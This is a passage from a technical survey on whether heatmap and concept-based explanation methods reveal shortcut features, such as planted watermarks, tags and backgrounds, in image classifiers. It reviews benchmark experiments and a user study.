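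A method with the property could still not identify shortcuts by itself, because core features are associated with the label too. The property can also be too strict. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that some features are informative only in combination, like the vertical and horizontal positions in the pictures of stars and moons. A method with the property would have to ignore both. (Martin and Haufe's own example, the product of two random inputs, works if the inputs are −1 or 1. With their values of 0 and 1, each input alone already helps to predict the product.)

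### One watermark in three kinds of training data

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps highlight a watermark because a network has learned to associate it with a class. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and watermarked some of them with a pale, translucent logo across the upper part. In the class-dependent version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and a third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using different random splits and starting points.

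The table shows the average AUC (also called AUROC) on each kind of test set.

| Watermark in training | Class-dependent test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUC of the networks with class-dependent training fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. Networks with balanced training did equally well on all three tests.

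Clark and colleagues then drew heatmaps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark by the average importance of all pixels in the picture. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means that it receives about 24% of the total importance. Without the watermark, the same area had a ratio of 1.0 to 1.2. These are the ratios with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs:

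| Method | Class-dependent training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Deconvolution passes a signal backwards through the network and drops negative values on the way. Gradient SHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP. The last two rows show versions of LRP with different rules.

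Every method gave the watermark extra importance in all three kinds of network, and most of all in networks trained without watermarks. Across all the networks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether training was class-dependent or balanced explained 2–3%. The 2–3% somewhat understates the effect of training, because it includes pictures without a watermark, where training made little difference.

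Clark and colleagues also applied an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and does not use a network. It gave the watermark a ratio of about 1.7, the same as most methods gave for the networks with balanced training. The results were similar when they placed the watermark at random positions instead of a fixed one.

They conclude that importance is "largely independent of the actual model". Their table doesn't support a claim that strong, since the ratio for LRP-αβ ranges from 1.7 to 3.0 on the same pictures. Some of the highlights may also be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks had a lower AUC on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their outputs. Networks with balanced training may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture, which would make the watermark a suppressor. Measuring how much each network's output changes when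 the watermark is added would show how many of the highlights are faithful.

But a faithful highlight could still mislead a developer looking for shortcuts, because the developer has only one network and no other to compare it with. A ratio of 1.8 could come from a network that uses the watermark as a shortcut, and a ratio of 2.4 from one trained on images without watermarks.

### Inverted colours and changed lightness

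A watermark has sharp edges and brightens the picture. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks performed about as well as the earlier ones. The AUC of the networks with class-dependent training fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on the balanced test, showing that they again relied on the watermark.

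For these networks, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it. A developer using one of these three methods could easily have missed the shortcut. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

The way these methods calculate scores probably explains much of the reversal. Integrated Gradients gives low scores to pixels close to its reference value, usually 0, so it would miss a black bar on an X-ray. In the ordinary encoding, 0 is black, so a bright watermark is far from the reference. In the reversed encoding, 0 is white, so the watermark is close to the reference and tends to get a low score. Gradient SHAP also used a reference of 0, and LRP-ε multiplies pixel values by weights in a similar way. The word "salience" in the paper's title is therefore a loose description of the cause, because an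 equally conspicuous watermark can score high or low depending on how the file stores brightness.

The last experiment changed whole pictures instead of adding a mark. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-dependent version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

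Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not the network had learned lightness as a shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, gave extra importance to lightness in both brightened and darkened pictures, but only for the networks that used it as a shortcut. In the watermark experiment, deconvolution had not distinguished the networks that used the shortcut from those that didn't.

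### How far the results reach

Clark and colleagues tested four methods, one of them in two versions, on small networks with three convolutional layers. Larger networks might give different results. They used each method's default settings, and better settings might separate the cases more clearly. But they point out that choosing the best settings usually requires knowing which features a heatmap should highlight, which developers of real models rarely know.

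LRP-αβ was partly sensitive to what the networks had learned. Adding the watermark raised its ratio by about 1.0 in networks with class-dependent training and by about 0.7 in those with balanced training. Someone with both kinds of network could find this difference useful, but a developer with only one network wouldn't know which increase to expect.

Clark and colleagues also used the absolute values of the LRP scores, discarding the signs that can show whether a region counts for or against a class. Delzer and Bender show why the signs could help. They added a watermark to portraits from CelebA and made it bolder in most pictures of smiling people. In their example heatmaps, a bold watermark counted towards "smiling" and against "not smiling". Balanced training should not make a network count a watermark consistently towards one class, so signed scores might distinguish such a network from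 one that has learned a shortcut. Testing this would require signed heatmaps from both kinds of network. LRP's developers do not seem to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues.

### Why the horse finding stands

The results of Clark and colleagues don't undermine the discovery of the horse tag, because the heatmap only identified the tag as a candidate, and an intervention test confirmed it. Adding the tag to the car picture changed the model's answer to "horse", and would have done so even if LRP had highlighted the tag only because it was conspicuous.

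Without such a test, how useful a highlight is depends on how often the method also highlights harmless features. Suppose one in ten conspicuous marks is a shortcut, and a method highlights 95% of the shortcuts. If it also highlights 90% of the harmless marks, about 10% of the highlighted marks are shortcuts, so a developer learns almost nothing from a highlight. If it highlights only 10% of the harmless marks, about 51% of the highlighted marks are shortcuts.

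Neither famous case provides these rates. The husky study used one classifier with one known shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported shortcuts that their heatmaps helped them find, so their paper would not include any that the heatmaps missed. Developers can expose a false alarm by editing the highlighted feature, but they can't expose a miss this way because the heatmap doesn't highlight the feature they would need to edit.

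## Testing explanation methods with planted features

Nobody can list every feature that a model trained on natural images uses, so researchers test explanation methods with a feature they add themselves. They add it to real photographs, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the explanation method identifies it. Zhou and colleagues call photographs modified this way a semi-natural dataset. Making the network use the planted feature is the difficult step, because a network can ignore even a feature that predicts the label perfectly.

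### Pasted objects and swapped backgrounds

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so neither gave any clue to the other. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. On images without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94% to 95.5%.

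A pasted dog matters more to a network that classifies objects than to one that classifies scenes, so heatmaps should give the dog more importance for the object network. Yang and Kim compare the two networks because the dog's true importance to either one is unknown. TCAV and Grad-CAM gave the largest differences in importance between the networks.

In a finer version, dogs appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in the pictures of zero to nine other scenes. The more scenes had dogs, the less a dog helped to identify a bamboo forest, and it was no help when all ten had them. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only bamboo forests had dogs, and from 95% to 93% when all ten scenes did. The importance that TCAV and Grad-CAM gave to the dog closely followed this change, while the importance given by the other methods changed much less.

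Yang and Kim also looked for false alarms by adding dog-like patches to pictures, designed to hardly affect a network's output. In over 80% of the pictures, most methods, with the exceptions of Grad-CAM and Gradient, gave the patch much more importance than the scenery it covered. This fits Clark and colleagues' later finding that methods can rate a conspicuous watermark as important whether or not a network has learned it as a shortcut.

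In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted pictures of just sky or bamboo, without animals, with 97% accuracy. The researchers took this as a sign that it had learned the background. They then compared heatmaps from 15 explanation methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background.

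On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the strict ideal, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal, which weights the background by the method's own heatmap for the same background without an animal. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background. But scores against the lenient ideal partly measure a method's agreement with itself. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, scored 0.98 against the lenient ideal and 0.075 against the strict one.

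### Why planting a feature is not enough

Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the birds and dogs could do well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. The 97% therefore shows that the network can classify images from the background, but not that it uses only the background. If it also recognises the dog, a heatmap that highlights the dog may be right, but would be scored as an error against the ideal map.

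They raise a similar objection to the pasted dogs. Even if a dog predicts "bamboo forest" well, a network can recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo. The network recognised 97% of the forests with the dog and 78% without it, which suggests that it used the dog. Zhou and colleagues reply that pictures altered in this way differ from the training images, which could itself cause mistakes. Since the network still recognised most of the forests without the dog, the bamboo also contributed, but nobody knows in what proportion.

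Cutting out objects creates another ambiguity. A bamboo background with a dog-shaped hole still shows the outline of a dog. If a heatmap highlights everything except the dog, the network may be using either the bamboo or the outline.

### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by weakening the link between the original picture and its label. For two classes, their procedure is as follows:

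1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$, and otherwise switch it to the other label.
2. Plant the feature according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is "common tern".
3. Train a network on these images and measure its accuracy on test images made in the same way.
4. If the accuracy is too high for a network that ignores the planted feature, measure how much importance the heatmaps give to that feature.

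Suppose the task is to tell common terns from Forster's terns, which look very similar, and $r = 0.7$. A network that recognised every bird perfectly but ignored the watermark would agree with the new labels 70% of the time. With $r = 0.2$, it would do best to name the wrong species every time, which would be right for 80% of the images. The highest accuracy it can expect is therefore

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

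With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin flips, so nothing in the original photograph helps predict them. Any accuracy above 50% must come from the planted feature or from luck.

The role of luck is easy to calculate. With 200 test images, 95% accuracy means at least 190 right answers. The probability of guessing that many is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\, 0.5^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}$$

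which is negligible. A narrow margin would be much weaker evidence. With $r = 0.7$, a network that ignored the watermark but recognised every bird would still have about a 7% chance of scoring 75% or more.

When the labels are random and the model's accuracy is near-perfect, the planted change is the only source of information about the label. This is a stronger guarantee than an intervention test gives on natural images, where removing a watermark shows that the watermark affects the output but not what else does.

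### Counting the places where a feature is missing

A network can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose every positive image has a watermark along the top edge and every negative image has one along the bottom. A network could check only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever that edge has no watermark. For a negative image, a correct heatmap would highlight the empty top edge. A test that accepts only heatmaps highlighting the watermark in the image would reject this one.

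Zhou and colleagues therefore count importance over the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the manipulations could have changed in that image. In the example, it includes both edges for every image, whatever its label. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, the share of importance inside the region $F$ is

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where the lower sum covers the whole image. With random labels and a near-perfect network, they expect a share close to 100%.

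### What the heatmaps found

Zhou and colleagues collected new photographs of easily confused bird species, with 1,000 training and 100 test images of each. The five manipulations they used were blurring the edges of the picture, dimming its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of species with random labels and a random manipulation applied only to the positive images. About 70% of the networks scored over 95%, and they drew heatmaps for these with Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

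No method consistently gave the planted region close to 100% of the importance. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A random heatmap would have given the region 40%, so SHAP's average was about halfway between chance and 100%. Its results also varied widely between manipulations.

The target is slightly too strict. Pixels outside the region can contribute to the accuracy in combination with pixels inside it, although Zhou and colleagues argue that outside pixels cannot contribute. Comparing the centre of a photograph with its edges helps to tell whether someone has dimmed the centre, just as a model may compare a mole with the skin around it. The edges are then suppressors, and a faithful heatmap could give them some importance. This hardly applies to the watermark, because a network can detect the lettering without using the rest of the picture.

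The methods had trouble even with the watermark, often giving its region less importance in negative images, which lacked it, than in positive images, which had it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts "negative" unless it detects the watermark. LIME works by hiding patches, so it can remove a watermark but can't test the effect of adding one. A developer who looked only at negative predictions could therefore miss the shortcut.

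Researchers can also look for a missing feature in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link each prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this revealed patch shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed.

Zhou and colleagues also drew heatmaps at several points during training. A network whose accuracy rises must be using the planted feature more, so the feature's share of the importance should rise too. This trend was clear with SHAP for watermarks, but weak or noisy for other methods and manipulations.

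They also varied how visible the manipulation was while keeping the region the same, for example by using watermark text between 7 and 15 pixels high. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, though the networks depended on small ones too. The other combinations showed no consistent trend, and no method found the less visible features reliably. Developers most need help with these features, since people can often spot the obvious ones without a heatmap.

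A test that no method could pass would be weak evidence about heatmaps, but a similar test on text shows that good results are possible. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. Attention weights, which show how heavily a network weights each word, gave articles 8.6% of the total, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review using only those, selected the articles almost perfectly in nearly every setting. But these models are designed to reveal their evidence, whereas heatmaps have to recover it from an ordinary network.

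### Dividing the credit between the bird and the watermark

With $r = 0.5$, the planted feature is the only clue to the label. In real data, a model can usually use core features as well as a shortcut, so Zhou and colleagues also tried values of $r$ up to 1. When $r$ is above 0.5, there is no single correct share for the planted region, but the Shapley value gives a lower limit.

Take $r = 0.7$ and a network with perfect accuracy. The two "players" are the planted region and the rest of the picture. Without either, accuracy is 50%. If the planted region joins first, accuracy rises to 100%, and the rest of the picture adds nothing. If the rest joins first, it raises accuracy to at most 70%, and the planted region adds the other 30 points. On average, the planted region contributes $(50 + 30)/2 = 40$ points and the rest contributes $(0 + 20)/2 = 10$, so the planted region should receive at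 least 80% of the importance. For a network with accuracy $p$, the general limit is

$$\frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

which becomes $1.5 - r$ when $p = 1$. With $r = 0.7$ and 95% accuracy, the limit is about 78%.

Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks with different values of $r$, and all scored over 95%. For watermarks, the importance that SHAP assigned to the planted region clearly fell as $r$ rose and the bird became a better clue. Gradient stayed within the predicted range too, but only for images with the watermark. The pattern did not appear for the other manipulations, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

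These results are less conclusive than those with random labels. Only SHAP is meant to compute Shapley values, so for the other methods a result outside the range is not necessarily a mistake. The limit also makes little sense when $r$ is close to 1. With $r = 1$, the labels are the original ones, and a network could reach 100% accuracy using only the bird. Under the formula, half of the importance would still have to go to a watermark that the network ignores, because the watermark correlates with the label. Zhou and colleagues note that this follows mechanically from the definition and leave open whether it is reasonable.

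### Tests with better results

Explanation methods sometimes find planted features. In Birchfield's example of cats and cars, the marker was a 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of the car pictures. On pictures with the marker, the highest-scoring pixel lay inside that square for 96% of the gradient maps and 100% of the Grad-CAM maps. On pictures without it, the highest-scoring pixel still lay in that part of the corner for 56% of the gradient maps and 92% of the Grad-CAM maps. Gradient maps again did worse when the feature was absent.

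This test is easier than the one with birds because only the highest-scoring pixel counts. A heatmap could pass with 5% of its importance in the corner and the rest spread thinly over the picture. The test is a reasonable way to check whether a person's eye would go to the corner, but less suited to measuring how much the network depends on the corner.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) introduces a method that scores concepts instead of pixels, and tests whether the scores follow a network's growing reliance on a shortcut. The experiment added a solid block, coloured by class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in ten-point steps. As the share rose, a gap in accuracy showed that the networks were relying more on the block and less on the actual content. The method's importance scores for real concepts closely followed this gap, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on a collection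 of everyday scenes. Each correlation is based on 11 networks, and a high correlation shows that the scores move in the right direction but doesn't show that their size is right.

### Unit tests and hand-built networks

Zhou and colleagues compare their procedure to unit tests, which programmers use to check that a small piece of software gives the right result in a simple case. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, extend the idea by building the networks as well as the data. They set a network's parameters by hand to make it follow a known rule, so they know exactly what the network uses. Each rule isolates one kind of behaviour.

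In one test, the output depends on an input whose value is 0, just as a diagnosis can depend on a heart rate of 0. Input × Gradient multiplies each input's value by its gradient, so it always gives such an input a score of 0. Its average squared error was 11.9, while the other methods had almost no error.

Another test contains inputs that cancel the effect of other inputs. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on this test, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.055. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same task, the errors were similar, at 0.060 for Integrated Gradients and 0.068 for the sampling method. They suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, which affects gradients less. The correct explanation is less certain for a trained network, but the comparison suggests that an artificial test can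 exaggerate a method's weakness.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in a widely used software library. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a test with irrelevant inputs because the library applied one of the method's steps in the wrong place. Moving the step to where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended reduced the error to 0. A developer using the library could have mistaken the programming mistake for a flaw in the network or the method.

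Lee and colleagues' image test uses trained networks. It places geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, either in balanced combinations or with backgrounds that partly predict the label. The table shows the share of importance that three methods placed on the shape:

| Network | Balanced backgrounds | Predictive backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 94–96% | 50–53% |
| Vision transformer | 68–71% | 49–58% |

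A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from any of them at any stage. Both rows change in the expected direction, since networks should use the background more when it helps. But nothing forced the transformers to use only the shape, so their lower share with balanced backgrounds could mean either that they use the background in some way or that the heatmaps are less accurate for them.

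Zhou and colleagues used only ResNet-34, a convolutional network, in their image tests, so their ranking may not apply to transformers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight network designs and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over. Their study shows that the methods behave differently on different networks, but it doesn't show which method is most faithful because it used proxy measures on natural images.

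### From planted to natural shortcuts

These results are harder to apply to shortcuts that nobody planted. Planted features tend to be single, strong and conspicuous, while natural shortcuts can be numerous, weak or invisible. In the test with random labels, for example, the manipulation is the only clue to the label and predicts it perfectly.

A high score on planted features can therefore overstate how many of a network's shortcuts a method would find. Suppose a method finds 95% of conspicuous marks and 20% of faint traces. It would score 95% on a benchmark of conspicuous watermarks. But if a network relied on one conspicuous mark and four faint traces, the method would find an average of $0.95 + 4 \times 0.20 = 1.75$ of the five shortcuts, or 35%.

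The usual reply is that the tests are only meant to catch bad methods. Yang and Kim concede that a good result on their images does not guarantee a good result on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. If a method's heatmap misses the one feature that a network depends on, there is little reason to trust the method on a network that depends on dozens.

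This argument works best when the planted test is easier than the real task, which isn't always so. A shifted colour in a broad stripe may be harder to locate than a small tag in a corner. Layer-wise relevance propagation found such a tag on the horse pictures, and a failure with colour stripes would not invalidate that finding. Failing a planted test counts most strongly against using the method to find similar features, and against the general claim that it reveals whatever a network uses.

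These tests can also be too easy to pass. Zhou and colleagues' image experiments measure whether a method finds a feature that matters, but not whether it leaves out features that don't. A method that highlighted every watermark would do well on watermarks even if its output didn't depend on the network. Their criteria include a check for this, using features unrelated to the label, but they applied it only to text. Yang and Kim's comparison of two networks on the same picture would detect such a method.

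Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods for removing shortcuts on one benchmark could do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem being solved. The same advice seems sensible for explanation methods, because their scores depend so much on what researchers plant.

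### More realistic plants

Some newer benchmarks use features that are harder to see or that have no fixed location. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a colour cast as well as a patch and a background. A colour cast covers the whole picture, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to highlight.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use a technique from computer security. They add a trigger pattern to some training images and give those images a false label, so a network can learn the false label only from the trigger. Some triggers are visible watermarks, and others are invisible patterns that differ from image to image. To test a heatmap, they replace its highest-scoring pixels with those from the original photograph. If the heatmap is right, this removes the trigger, and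 the network predicts the true label again.

Restoring pixels from a real version of the same picture largely avoids the main problem with deletion tests, which replace pixels with grey or black. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that partly restored images may still differ a little from the training images. Their invisible triggers show that planted features can be inconspicuous, though each is still a single strong signal.

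Zhou and colleagues suggested that image generators could produce more realistic features. Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, do this for brain scans. A generator adds a lesion inside a chosen box on a healthy scan and leaves every pixel outside the box unchanged, so anything that distinguishes the altered scan from the original must lie inside the box. Both kinds of generator they tried produced some convincing lesions and some failures, such as gaps where brain tissue should be.

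The generated lesions imitate artificial lesions rather than real disease, because the generators learned from healthy scans to which other researchers had added lesions made of smoothed noise. By a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, the diffusion model, which is the better-known type of generator, produced scans that were slightly further from the diseased set than healthy scans were (7.6 compared with 5.8). Wilming and colleagues note that this score mostly reflects the unchanged parts of the scan, and that expert readers would have to judge the images before any clinical use.

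Even a perfect artificial lesion would not fully test whether a method can find shortcuts, because it imitates a core feature. Shortcuts such as a scanner's contrast affect the whole image, so they can't be marked with a box. In a broader set of tests on black-and-white images, tables and time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found significant limitations in nine widely used methods. So far, no method has passed all the tests.

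### Rehearsing on a known shortcut

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers analyse a real model, they do a "dry run" of the planned explanation method on models trained so that they are guaranteed to use a known feature. This advice does not depend on whether benchmark rankings carry over. The dry run can use the same kind of images and network design as the real project, which removes two of the differences that make published results hard to apply.

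*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test with planted features. Before relying on a method that ranks concepts by their importance, the researchers tried it on artificial images with eight pairs of features, such as red or green, left or right, and one shape or many. This let them compare the method's ranking with the measured effect of each feature. They found that the method can identify the right feature but give it an unexpected name. For striped and solid shapes, the top concepts were "bars" and "cube", which makes sense because all the shapes were rectangles.

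For the X-rays with timestamps, a developer could remove the real stamps, assign the labels at random, and add a new mark to every image labeled "cancer". If a network scores 95% on the test images, it must be using the mark, and the heatmaps should highlight it. The developer should repeat this with a fainter mark and with a change that has no clear location, such as a slight shift in contrast. The developer should also train a second network on images where the mark is unrelated to the label. If the two networks' heatmaps look the same, a highlighted mark in the real model is very weak evidence that the model uses it.

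## Whether people can find a shortcut they were not told about

In a dry run, the developer knows what the planted mark looks like and where it is. With a real model, the developer has to notice an unfamiliar feature and then decide that it matters. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) study this situation, using the example of an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To find out whether explanations would help, they built networks with known shortcuts and compared the networks' explanations. They also asked 200 people to judge such networks, and warned only some participants about possible shortcuts.

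### Networks that follow a tag, a stripe or a blur

The networks estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or named a dog's breed. Adebayo and colleagues created a shortcut by altering the training images of a single class. They added a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background. In the hand X-rays, the altered class was "pre-puberty", one of five age groups.

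A network could still ignore the added signal, so they gave each one a spurious score. They took clean images that the network did not already assign to the altered class $c$, added the signal $s$, and measured the share that moved to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+s) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network predicts for image $x$. Suppose a network assigns 160 of 200 hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 144 of those to "pre-puberty". Its score is 144/160, or 0.9.

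Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Their results therefore cover very strong reliance and almost none, but not the moderate reliance that may be common in practice. A score of 0.9 shows only that the tag can override the hand, and the hand may still contribute to the output. Zhou and colleagues largely rule out this possibility by using random labels.

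### Three comparisons between heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues drew heatmaps using Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of Gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. They then compared the heatmaps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
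- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal networks' heatmaps for the same clean image. It represents a person who has no tagged images to inspect. A high value is bad, because the heatmap would look normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for the same tagged image. A high value is bad, because a network that ignores the tag would look like one that uses it.

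All three use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + k_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + k_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + k_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is the final score, and identical images score 1. If two windows have the same average and variance, their SSIM is roughly the correlation between their pixels. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

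These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The spurious network's heatmaps were fairly close to the ideal when the image contained the tag, but not when it contained the blur. The methods did little better on knees and dogs, where the highest value was 0.35. The ideal map may be too strict for the blur, as it was for Zhou and colleagues' dimmed pictures, because a network could compare the blurred background with the sharp hand. The exact figures are also uncertain, because a table in the paper's appendix lists much higher similarities to a ground truth for the blur (0.49–0.92) under a different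 name.

The false-alarm results are a problem even when the shortcut is a visible tag. With three of the four methods, the two networks' heatmaps were more alike when the image had a tag (0.51–0.55) than when it didn't (0.35–0.39). A person trying to tell the networks apart would need the heatmaps to be less alike on tagged images.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's heatmaps on the dog pictures with the ideal map for the tag. The similarity was 0.73–0.81, compared with 0.71–0.88 for the network that relied on the tag. With the Gradient method, the normal network scored higher. The heatmaps and the ideal map may both be mostly dark, which would raise the similarity whatever they highlight. But the result agrees with the later experiments of Clark and colleagues, in which networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it extra importance.

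### Inspecting only clean images

The cause-for-concern scores alone don't support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that heatmaps of clean images do not reveal the tag. Across all three tasks, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the heatmaps of the spurious and normal networks differed considerably. Only Guided Backprop gave similar maps for both (0.64–0.75), and its maps are known to change little even when a network's later layers are randomised.

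The conclusion still holds for a developer who has no normal network to compare theirs with. Even with one, they would need to know how much heatmaps differ between two normal networks that started from different random seeds. The tables do not include that comparison, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the tag.

In an image without the tag, a faithful heatmap could at most highlight the empty place where the tag would be, and a person would have to guess why.

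A developer who looks at ten images chosen at random could easily miss a rare signal, but would probably see a tag that marks a whole class. If a fifth of the images have the tag, all ten will be clean about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). If one image in a hundred has it, all ten will be clean about 90% of the time. A developer who sees the tag would still have to recognise it as a problem.

### Concepts and training images

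TCAV tests only the concepts that a user supplies. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied pictures of the tag and the stripe, the scores showed the networks' reliance on them, but supplying pictures of the blur did not show the reliance on it. For the anatomical concepts that a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues call these scores highly similar, but that is too strong, because a test on so few concepts could easily miss a difference.

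Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, so the user would not have to think of the tag. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Rankings of influential training images helped reveal the shortcut only if the user started from a tagged test image. For such an image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags when the network was spurious. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image. This share was also higher for the spurious network, so someone who relied on it would have had more confidence in the worse network.

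### What 200 participants decided

In their user study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, though only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

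| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were not warned did not conclusively reject the spurious network, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the group shown TCAV conclusively rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who do not already know the shortcut.

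"Ineffective" is a little too strong, because some explanations did help participants who had not been told about the shortcut. Without explanations, these participants gave both networks a 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the network that had learned the shortcut one point lower than the normal one. Rankings of training images lowered the ratings of both networks, which looks more like general doubt than detection of the shortcut.

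General doubt may also explain part of the result for informed participants. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median by one point for both networks, so the gap between them stayed the same. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the real gap could be larger. In any case, an engineer with only one network and a rating of 3 would be undecided and wouldn't know from the rating what to fix.

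### Testers who noticed but did not reject

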